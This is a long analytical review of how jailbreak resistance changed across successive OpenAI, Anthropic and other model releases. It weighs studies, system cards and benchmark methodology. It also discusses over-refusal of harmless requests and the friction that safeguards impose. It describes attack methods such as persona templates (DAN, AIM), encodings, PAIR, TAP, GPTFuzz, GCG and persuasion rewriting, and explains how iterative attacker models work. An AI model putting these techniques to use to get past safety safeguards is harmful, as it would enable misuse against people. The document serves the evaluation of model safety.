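There are reasons to treat the 80% figure with caution. The rewriting makes a question milder, and Takemoto acknowledges that the question's meaning can drift after several rounds. The judge was GPT-3.5, which may have accepted some answers that would not satisfy a real attacker. The attack was also allowed as many as 25 tries, and the comparison across snapshots doesn't include the number used, so the updates could have made the attack slower without lowering its success rate.

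### Why the two GPT-3.5 studies disagree on the numbers

Shen and colleagues report a 10.3% success rate for shared prompts on the November snapshot, and Takemoto reports 51.3%. Most of the difference comes from how they count successes. Shen and colleagues average over all attempts, while Takemoto counts a question as a success if any of 24 attempts works.

Differences in counting can't explain the results for the plain questions, however. Takemoto asked each question 25 times and found that the November snapshot answered 34.4% of them at least once. Shen and colleagues found that it answered 41.6% of single attempts at the same questions. More tries should produce more successes, so Takemoto's judge was almost certainly stricter, and the rates in the two studies aren't comparable. The timing differs too, since one study found an 11-point fall by June and the other found a fall of about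 one point. Both found a large drop by November for prompts that people had already published.

Takemoto's results also cast some doubt on the earlier comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On GPT-4, the 24 shared prompts got answers to 35.4% of the questions, compared with 46.9% for simply asking each question up to 25 times. Takemoto attributes this to users having written many of the prompts for GPT-3.5. If so, part of GPT-4's advantage in Liu and colleagues' study may have come from attacks that suited the older model better.

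### Retesting every two weeks

Comparing dated snapshots of a model shows that it changed, but not when users of the hosted version would have noticed. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under their undated names, rerunning black-box attacks every two weeks in early 2024 with 160 questions in 16 categories. GPT-4 judged each reply on three points, and its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640.

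On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR began to do worse on February 16. Persona templates and most disguises, such as encodings, largely stopped working. TAP, a branching version of PAIR, still worked fairly well, and so did GPTFuzz, which randomly changes existing templates and keeps the ones that succeed. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz are the attacks that produce new prompts for each target, so this result matches Takemoto's, which came from different methods.

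On February 16, OpenAI switched the gpt-3.5-turbo alias to its January 2024 snapshot, which explains the date of the sudden drop. Until then, according to Chu and colleagues, the alias had still pointed to the June 2023 snapshot, even though OpenAI had announced a move to the November one in December. People who used the alias therefore skipped the November version. The drop may well have come from the safeguard that Shen and colleagues had already found in that version, carried over into the January one. If so, the two studies recorded the same improvement.

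Chu and colleagues saw only minor declines in attack success on GPT-4, for one persona template and for Base64. These results can't show whether updating GPT-4 was effective, because its alias pointed to the June 2023 snapshot the whole time. They are still useful as a control. The fortnightly results varied little when the model stayed the same, which makes it more likely that the new snapshot caused the drop on GPT-3.5. Chu and colleagues attribute the small changes on GPT-4 to minor unannounced updates, but chance could also have produced them.

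Chu and colleagues also tested AIM, the template that Chen and colleagues had used. It succeeded on 62% of the questions put to GPT-4, compared with 31% in the earlier study. Both studies apparently used the same June snapshot, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4 became easier to attack. It probably comes mostly from the questions, because GPT-4 answered 38% of Chu and colleagues' questions with no jailbreak and only 5% of Chen and colleagues'.

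### Patches or a general gain?

Known prompts could fail because of a patch aimed at them or a general gain in robustness, and the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. The evidence is mixed. The November snapshot refused to add one and one, which looks like the result of a patch. But GPT-4 also became more cautious with plain questions in June 2023, which looks like a broader change, though not necessarily an improvement in identifying what is harmful.

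A filter alone can produce much of the pattern. Chu and colleagues placed Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that detects jailbreak prompts, in front of their target models and left the models themselves unchanged. Averaged across those models, the success rate of one popular template fell from 41% to zero, while PAIR fell only from 61% to 53% and TAP from 64% to 59%. OpenAI's change in February can't have worked in quite the same way, because Prompt-Guard also cut GPTFuzz from 55% to 1%, whereas GPTFuzz still worked fairly well after OpenAI's update. But in both cases, someone who tested only shared templates would have thought the defense worked very well.

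Training against known attacks can have effects that fall between the two explanations. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for comparing attacks and defences, includes an experiment on a small model with published weights. The researchers trained it against GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal calculations to build a string of text that defeats its refusals. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% on two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The training also improved the model's resistance to every other attack, but less so for methods unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP. If OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on prompts from Reddit and Discord, the model may likewise have become more resistant to other prompts, by varying amounts. That would fit the decline of so many obscure templates.

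*Robustness Over Time* (2023), however, tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen and concluded that the updated models were no more robust to its adversarial queries than their predecessors. The queries were meant to cause misclassification and hallucination as well as jailbreaks, so the result does not measure jailbreak resistance alone. It is still a reason to doubt that the popular templates were representative.

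To tell whether an update blocked particular attacks or made the model more resistant in general, a researcher would need attacks that the developer couldn't have prepared for, the same budget for both versions, and a count of the tries behind each success. Takemoto came closest, with a rewriting attack that made new prompts for every snapshot within the same limit of 25 tries, and found no sign that GPT-3.5 had become harder to break. But this result covers only one simple method on one model, and it doesn't include the number of tries per success, which might have revealed a smaller improvement.

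## What do developers report about their own successive models?

OpenAI reports large gains in jailbreak resistance between some of its successive models, along with two clear setbacks. Anthropic describes some of its recent models as about as resistant as earlier ones. These results, which come from launch announcements and system cards, are valuable because a company can attack its old and new models under the same conditions, with its safety classifiers switched off, which outsiders usually can't do. But the company chooses the attacks, and it replaces them once its models pass nearly every time.

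### The 82% figure for GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) illustrates this figure with a plain request for help making a bomb, which an early version of GPT-4 answered and a later one refused. The figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI discusses those separately in the report and acknowledges that they still worked.

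The 82% is also a relative fall, so it could mean a drop from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. The report does give the underlying rates for another test, of how often a model produces toxic text: 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4.

When Liu and colleagues tested actual jailbreaks that spring, the success rate was only about 14% lower on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, in relative terms. They used different questions and judged replies differently, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 82% for plain harmful requests. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-4 had improved much more at refusing plain harmful requests than at refusing the same kinds of request inside a jailbreak.

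### Old and new models on the same test

OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that its policies, graders and test prompts change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. The table therefore pairs models only where OpenAI published both results in the same document. Except in the GPT-4 row, each score is the share of attacks the model resisted, so higher is better. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts alongside any of the scores.

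| Older model | Newer model | Test | Older score | Newer score | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Requests for disallowed content | Baseline | 82% fewer responses | Not stated |
| GPT-5 Instant (October 2025) | GPT-5.1 Instant | StrongREJECT, filtered | 85.0% | 97.6% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | StrongREJECT, filtered | 97.6% | 87.8% | Not stated |
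| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | StrongREJECT, filtered | 95.9% | 97.5% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | Not stated, but OpenAI credits the model's training |

The three StrongREJECT rows come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. StrongREJECT is an academic test that puts harmful requests inside known jailbreaks. In OpenAI's adaptation, a grading model checks whether each reply breaks the company's own policies. Thinking models reason at length before answering, and Instant models are the quicker versions.

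Scores near 100% are easier to interpret as failure rates. The failure rate fell from 4.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 2.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a relative fall of 39%. In a test of 500 prompts, that would be a difference of eight replies, which could easily be chance. The drop in GPT-5.2 Instant's score would be a difference of about 49 replies in the same test, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. Astra had the largest gain in percentage points, with its failure rate falling from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four-fifths.

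### When a test becomes too easy

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI presents two of the new models as successors to GPT-4o and o3. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, the card's results for GPT-5 on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, were comparable with those of both older models. GPT-5 may have been no harder to jailbreak, or the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference.

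OpenAI's later changes to the test support the second explanation. By the time it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it had removed the prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Without this change, OpenAI said, the test was "highly saturated", meaning that most scores were close to the maximum.

Suppose such a filter removes 800 of a test's 1,000 prompts because every model handles them safely. A model that fails on 50 prompts scores 95% on the full test but 75% on the remaining 200. A better model that fails on 25 scores 97.5% on the full test and 87.5% on the filtered one. The gap grows from 2.5 points to 12.5, although neither model has changed and the better one still fails half as often. The filter makes differences easier to see, but someone who compared the better model's 87.5% on the filtered test with the weaker model's 95% on the full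 one would wrongly conclude that the weaker model was safer.

OpenAI had already made a similar change to its tests of harmful requests without jailbreaks. Its "Standard" tests became saturated, so it introduced "Production Benchmarks", built from difficult examples in real conversations. By September 2026 its jailbreak tests had changed again. The jailbreak section of the Astra card has one test with a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, and another in which the attackers adapt over several turns. It doesn't use StrongREJECT.

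Another group of tests, which measured resistance to instructions hidden in emails and other outside material, became obsolete in nine months. On the email test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 57.5% and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.7%. OpenAI cautioned that the test examples came from the same data it had used for training, so the scores didn't show how well the models would resist new attacks. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired its older tests of this kind because recent models were scoring near the maximum.

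In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that it too updated its tests, revising those on tracking and surveillance to keep its multi-turn evaluations in line with new threats and attackers' behaviour.

These changes are sensible, but they mean that scores from before and after them can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.5% on filtered StrongREJECT in December 2025, and Astra scored 91.5% on the cybersecurity jailbreaks in September 2026. The second test is almost certainly much harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out seven months after GPT-5.2, scored only 59% on it. Astra's lower score is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's models had become easier to jailbreak.

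Multiplying the relative improvements together would be just as wrong. The 82% fall for GPT-4 apparently concerns plain requests, while Astra's four-fifths fall concerns jailbreaks about hacking, and several releases between them have no common test. A company could join two tests into one series only if it ran both on the same models for at least one release and both measured the same kind of resistance.

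### Prompts chosen because older models failed

A new test can also exaggerate the improvement if its prompts come from attacks on older models. The fixed prompts in the Astra card, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, have this problem. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak its past models, then ran those prompts on GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with the production safeguards off. Astra refused at a high rate, and the two older models did worse. OpenAI says it expected this because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models.

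Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, and their failures are independent. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the older model, the older model will resist 0% of them and the newer one about 90%. Models from the same company share many weaknesses, so the newer model's apparent advantage should be smaller in practice, but the effect still made GPT-4o look more resistant than it was when Mehrotra and colleagues reused prompts that had beaten GPT-4.

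To guard against a misleading result, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate training data. Astra's high scores are therefore unlikely to come only from training on one attacker's style of prompt. But if the held-out attacker was also run against older models, its prompts still put those models at a disadvantage.

The multi-turn test is better evidence, because the attackers can adapt to the model they are attacking. OpenAI gives them *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Allowing many attempts magnifies small differences between models. If attempts were independent, raising the chance of resisting each one from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance of resisting all of 100 attempts from 37% to 90%.

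Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against, so this result is better evidence of a general gain in robustness than the results on fixed prompts. But the attackers still came from OpenAI's own red-teaming (its attempts to break its own models), and outsiders may try attacks that these don't.

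### Setbacks

Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2 Instant failed on 12.2% of the filtered StrongREJECT prompts, about five times the 2.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI found that some of the failures were grading errors, while the rest seemed to be a real decline on some requests about illicit activity. On the Production Benchmarks, the Instant model also did worse on illicit requests, with its score falling from 85.3% to 82.7%, while the Thinking model improved from 85.6% to 95.3%.

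The result also depends on which models are compared. Among the Instant models, the October version of GPT-5 scored 85.0%, GPT-5.1 scored 97.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 87.8%, so GPT-5.2 looks slightly better than GPT-5 but much worse than GPT-5.1. On a test of compliance with OpenAI's cybersecurity policy, which used examples from real traffic, the Thinking models' scores fell from 90.0% for GPT-5 to 86.6% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 96.6% for GPT-5.2. That test doesn't measure jailbreaks specifically, but it is further evidence that safety scores can rise and fall between releases.

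OpenAI reported a more recent setback with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company wrote in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it adjusted how the models handle high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly but describes it as only partly mitigated.

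SecureBio, an outside group, found a related weakness before the release when it tested several versions of the model with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a benchmark about evading screening, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI about this on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated version without classifiers refused every request, but this doesn't show how it would handle requests that SecureBio hadn't reported.

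Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout SecureBio's testing, so a test of the finished product would not have shown the change in the model. This is a good reason for developers to publish results with classifiers off, even though customers never use the models that way.

Anthropic's recent results are less dramatic. It says Sonnet 5 performed comparably overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its safeguards tests. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed safety results compared with Mythos 5 and says that testers found no jailbreak of critical severity. "Critical" is a grade based on the harm a jailbreak makes possible, and Anthropic published an early draft of such a grading framework when it redeployed Fable 5. This finding is reassuring about the worst cases, but it doesn't measure how often less serious jailbreaks worked.

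The rules can also change between models. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a looser rule than Fable 5's. In June, Amazon's researchers had to get past Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify vulnerabilities, but a similar answer from Fable 5.1 might not count as a jailbreak. Testing Fable 5.1 under the old rules would make it look weaker, while results under the new rules wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones.

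According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest pair still differ only in their safeguards. Comparing an old Mythos with a new Fable would therefore mix a change of model with a change of safeguards.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for resisting jailbreaks, so a gain in resistance means more when the developer also shows that the model still answers harmless questions. OpenAI acknowledged that an early version of GPT-4 sometimes refused unnecessarily, as when it was asked where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version discouraged smoking and then answered. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 followed the company's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5 on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice and self-harm.

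OpenAI's system card for its o1 reasoning models, partly reposted on a Chinese website as *OpenAI 放大招 12天第一项论文*, gives separate scores for the share of replies that are not unsafe and the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The harmless requests include some that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. The o1 models matched or beat GPT-4o on disallowed content and did substantially better on a harder set of requests.

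OpenAI reports that Astra is what it calls a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning it handled harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. It also refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer unnecessary warnings. This makes it less likely that Astra's jailbreak scores rose only because it refuses more requests of every kind. But the comparison covers requests in general, so it could hide extra refusals in a narrow field such as computer security.

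There are signs that stronger cybersecurity safeguards make models less useful for legitimate work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking became slightly less specific in its answers to harmless cybersecurity questions, and somewhat less specific on riskier questions with legitimate uses. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol's stronger safeguards cause friction for harmless users.

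Anthropic has had to relax a model's safeguards after release. Its August update to Fable 5 removed most of the biology blocks, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still barred potentially harmful work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. Because the August update came after that launch, Fable 5's users may already have had some of this improvement before Fable 5.1 came out.

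### How far to trust the developers' figures

The large differences within a single system card are good evidence that something improved. OpenAI ran the same prompts on both models, used the same grader, and could test the model separately from the filters around it. It also reran its older models in their latest versions, so the comparison doesn't depend on old scores, although it may understate the improvement since those models launched. OpenAI also published the declines in GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-6.2, which it would have left out if it only wanted publicity.

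The size of the improvement is much less certain. OpenAI decides which attacks to include and when to retire them, and outsiders can't repeat a test without its prompts. They also can't check whether the prompts resemble the training data, or whether Sol's 59% reflects a weak model or prompts collected because they worked on Sol. The confidence intervals in the Astra card help readers judge chance variation between replies, but not whether the prompts are representative.

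Grading errors add a less obvious bias. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.2 Instant's low StrongREJECT score and found that grading errors were partly responsible. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a low score for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A company has less reason to investigate a score of 98%, so it is more likely to find errors that lowered its model's score than harmful replies that the grader missed.

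## What happens when outsiders run the same attacks on successive releases?

Outsiders who ran the same attacks on successive releases did not find steady improvement. In the most detailed study, fixed disguises and templates almost never worked, but the newest of three Claude models did worst against the attacks tried on all three. A second study reports that prompts written by professional testers succeeded more often on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although its own figures for text prompts show a slightly lower success rate on the newer OpenAI model. In a third test, a public jailbreak written for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. Outside researchers choose their own attacks and don't depend on a company to publish a bad result. But they see only the models' replies, and both larger studies changed something besides the target model between rounds.

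### Three Claude models and four kinds of attack

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence first posted *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* in June 2026. The first version covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later. Fable 5.1 is the direct successor to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 belongs to a less capable line that Anthropic still sold alongside Fable 5, so Fable 5 is a different product from Opus 4.8 as well as a newer release.

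The test set contains 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories, ranging from hate speech to computer crime. Franco sent the attacks through a single hosted gateway and used four families:

- **Fixed disguises and templates.** A script put each request into six prepared forms from a published toolkit called h4rm3l, including Base64, a cipher and a DAN-style persona.
- **One-shot persuasion (PAP).** An attacker model rewrote each request once, using persuasion techniques of the kind that Zeng and colleagues catalogued, and saw none of the target's replies.
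- **Iterative revision (PAIR).** The attacker model rewrote its prompt after each refusal.
- **Tree search (TAP).** The attacker model explored several revisions at once and kept the most promising. Franco's settings allowed at most 36 prompts per request, compared with 400 in the original version.

During each attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked like successes. Franco counted a flagged reply as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful. This check removed 6% to 85% of the flagged replies, depending on the attack and the target. Only flagged replies went to the judges, so any successes the scoring model missed were not counted, and Franco treats the results as lower bounds.

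| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative revision | 7.66% (partial) | 4.70% (partial) | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The row for iterative revision can't be used to rank the models. It covers 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, because a bug stopped the Fable 5 run. Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost.

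The study's clearest result is for fixed attacks. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if every success was on a different request, these attacks got answers to only about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Similar fixed attacks worked about three-quarters of the time on GPT-4 in spring 2023. The tests differ too much to calculate an improvement, but stricter judging alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

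Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on leading models. That conclusion may be too strong, because the test applied six published transformations one at a time, and combinations were much more effective in Wei and colleagues' tests.

The last row of the table is the fairest overall comparison because all three models faced persuasion and tree search on identical requests. Attacks succeeded about half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, and about three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Tree search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, with 667 and 685 successes out of 7,826. Almost all of the difference between them comes from persuasion, which succeeded 235 times on Opus 4.8 and 597 times on Fable 5.1.

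### Attempts that got no reply

The models also differed in how often they replied at all. In the matched attempts, Opus 4.8 returned some text 91.0% of the time, Fable 5.1 76.4% and Fable 5 only 56.1%. A blank reply can't contain anything harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low attack success rate however badly it behaves the rest of the time. The overall rate is a product of two numbers:

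success rate over all attempts = share of attempts that got a reply × success rate among those replies

For tree search on Fable 5, that is about 52% × 9.7% = 5.0%. The next table shows the two factors separately. Franco gives the success rates, and each attack's reply rate is one success rate divided by the other.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
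| Share that got a reply | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Share that got a reply | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Excluding blank replies almost eliminates Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search, but not its advantage against persuasion. When Fable 5 replied to a persuasive prompt, it gave a harmful answer less than 1% of the time, compared with almost 10% for Fable 5.1. Franco therefore interprets the persuasion result as a real decline in robustness and the tree-search result as mostly a difference in willingness to reply.

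That second reading is only partly right. In the study's limitations discussion, Franco puts the remaining tree-search gap between the two Fable models at exactly zero, but the study's table gives rates of 9.7% and 12.1%. With thousands of replies from each model, chance is unlikely to explain that difference. If Fable 5 had replied as often as Fable 5.1, and its replies had been no safer than they were, tree search would have succeeded on about 7.1% of requests. The actual rate for Fable 5.1 was 8.75%, so more frequent replies explain a little over half of the increase from Fable 5's 5.0%. For persuasion, the same calculation gives less than 0.6%, far below the actual 7.6%.

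A blank reply is also hard to interpret. Franco treats it as the model declining to engage, but a model that declines in its own words returns text, which would count here as a reply. Many of the blanks may instead have come from a safety classifier that stopped the request, or from errors at the gateway. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards at Fable 5's launch as conservative, though they intervened in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. If the gateway had passed blocked queries to Opus 4.8, as Claude's app does, some of the harmful answers credited to Fable 5 would have come from Opus 4.8. The large number of blanks suggests that the gateway usually didn't pass these queries on.

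An attacker gets nothing from a blank reply, so the rates over all attempts are the better measure of the product. The rates among replies come closer to measuring the model behind the classifiers, but they aren't directly comparable because each model replied to a different set of prompts. Fable 5's 9.7% would understate the underlying model's vulnerability if a classifier blocked the requests the model would have handled worst, and overstate it if the classifier mostly blocked requests the model would have refused anyway. Comparing the models only on requests that drew a reply from all three would reduce this problem.

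### Different weaknesses in each model

Success rates also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On the matched attacks, Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, while both Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A test set with many more requests about computer crime would have given Opus 4.8 the worst average instead of Fable 5.1.

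Fable 5's gains over Opus 4.8 were concentrated in a few areas. Tree search succeeded 274 fewer times on Fable 5, and three of the ten categories (cybersecurity, criminal and economic harm, and child safety) account for 229 of that difference. Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 in three others, which cover political information, advice and decision-making, and social harms such as hate speech. This pattern is consistent with Anthropic having strengthened its safeguards in particular fields, but Franco's data can't show what the company changed.

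The child safety results show how testing only one attack can mislead. Tree search succeeded on 76 of these requests with Fable 5 and 41 with Fable 5.1, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted fixes work. But persuasion successes on the same requests rose from 1 to 34. The combined total barely changed, from 77 to 75, so the category was about as exposed as before, and attackers could now exploit much of the weakness without a search.

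### How many judges have to agree

Franco kept each judge's verdict, so it is possible to see how the results change with the number of votes needed for a success.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (used for the main results) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
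| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best at every threshold. Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two votes are enough for a success, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more are needed. The table doesn't support Franco's suggestion that any bias in the panel leaves the gaps between models intact because all three faced the same judges. Requiring five votes instead of four cuts the success rate by 76% for Opus 4.8 but by only 50% for Fable 5.1.

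The unanimous row depends heavily on one judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which found 20% of the flagged replies harmful. The other four judges found between 58% and 67% harmful. Requiring more votes also widens the gap between the two Fable models, from 2.2 times with one vote to 5 times with five. Franco takes this as a sign that the harm found in Fable 5.1's replies was real and not just noise in the judging. That seems plausible, but the gap would also widen if the attacks on Fable 5.1 were better written and drew out fuller answers.

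Nobody has checked the main results by hand at scale, but Franco read a small sample of Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had marked as unsafe. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge reading only the first lines would have marked those replies as safe.

### A newer attacker for the newer model

The attacks on Fable 5.1 may well have been better written, because a different model wrote them. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Qwen3.8-27B, a later model in the same family, wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco switched models because the older one was no longer the strongest attacker available. A real attacker would also upgrade, so this is a reasonable way to estimate current risk, but it makes it harder to tell whether Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5 or faced better attacks.

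Franco gives three reasons to think the new attacker can't explain all of the change in results. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, yet tree search became less successful on child-safety requests. And a better attacker should improve every kind of attack by a similar amount, but persuasion improved far more than tree search.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because a better writer might help persuasion much more than tree search. Persuasion gets a single attempt, so it depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can recover from a bad first prompt. Still, persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, which is a lot to attribute to the writer. When Takemoto changed the model that rewrote prompts for GPT-3.5, the success rate varied only between 65% and 81%.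 Franco seems right to conclude that the direction of the change is credible but its size isn't.

The tree search on Fable 5.1 also used a different scoring model. The judges upheld 94% of the successes flagged in that search but only 60% of those flagged in the search on Fable 5. A search stops when the scorer flags a success, so the earlier scorer probably ended some searches on a false success when a few more prompts might have found a real one. That would make Fable 5 look more resistant than it was. The later scorer may have missed more real successes, which would make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it was. Neither effect applies to the persuasion attack, which used the same scorer for both models.

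Franco suggests rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker. This would help, but it would no longer test the system from June. Anthropic has since loosened the biology safeguards and, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, added a new classifier. If the newer attacker did no better than the old one, the new classifier could be the reason, while any improvement on biology requests could be due to the looser safeguards.

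### The same 726 prompts on two generations

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used a fixed set of prompts and human judges. The researchers, from the data company Appen, had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half presented the same requests with an image. Role play was the most common strategy, used in 254 prompts, followed by persuasion in 124 and instructions not to refuse in 108.

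The researchers sent every prompt as a single message to models from four companies, and later sent the same prompts to those companies' newer models. People who didn't know which model had written a reply rated its harmfulness from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings, but they cover only 726 prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, and each reply received 12 to 16 ratings on average.

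These are the success rates for the 363 text-only prompts, from the paper's appendix:

| Company | Older model | Newer model | Older rate | Newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 30% | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 63% | 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 31% | 33% |

Ford and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often on the newer models, by 8 percentage points for OpenAI and 10 for Anthropic, when text and image prompts are combined. OpenAI's increase comes entirely from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9% to 27%. On text, only Anthropic's rate rose clearly. Text attacks succeeded four points less often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, but with 363 prompts that difference could be chance.

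### An error in the GPT-4o figures

The paper gives two different success rates for GPT-4o. Its main text reports 0.043 on text prompts for GPT-4o and 0.262 for GPT-5, a sixfold rise, but the paper also describes the change as a 4% decrease. The appendix reports 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for GPT-5, which matches the decrease if "4%" means four percentage points.

The raw ratings show that the appendix is right. People rated 19% of GPT-4o's replies as harmful to some degree, counting text and images together, which matches the appendix's combined rate of 0.19. The main text's rates of 0.043 for text and 0.067 for images can't average to 0.19. The 0.043 is almost certainly a mistake, and comparing it with GPT-5's 0.262 would wrongly suggest that safety collapsed. The main text also exaggerates Anthropic's increase, because it puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 0.03, while the appendix gives it 0.12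 on text.

### Mild harm and missing refusals

The raw ratings also show that a "success" in this study means any rating above 1. That includes "mildly harmful", which the researchers defined as having a minor, negligible impact. The ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic break down as follows, with text and images combined:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
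| Outright refusal | 62.8% | 0.4% | 12.9% | 1.4% |
| Other harmless reply | 17.9% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Mildly harmful | 4.0% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Moderately harmful or worse | 15.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 8.2% |

(The paper prints 1.73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals, but its count of 119 out of 8,712 ratings is 1.4%.)

The increase in successful attacks on OpenAI's models is entirely in the mild category. If only responses that were at least moderately harmful counted as successes, GPT-5 would have done better than GPT-4o even with the image prompts included, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have done worse than its predecessor. As in Franco's study, which of two models looks safer depends on the threshold for harm.

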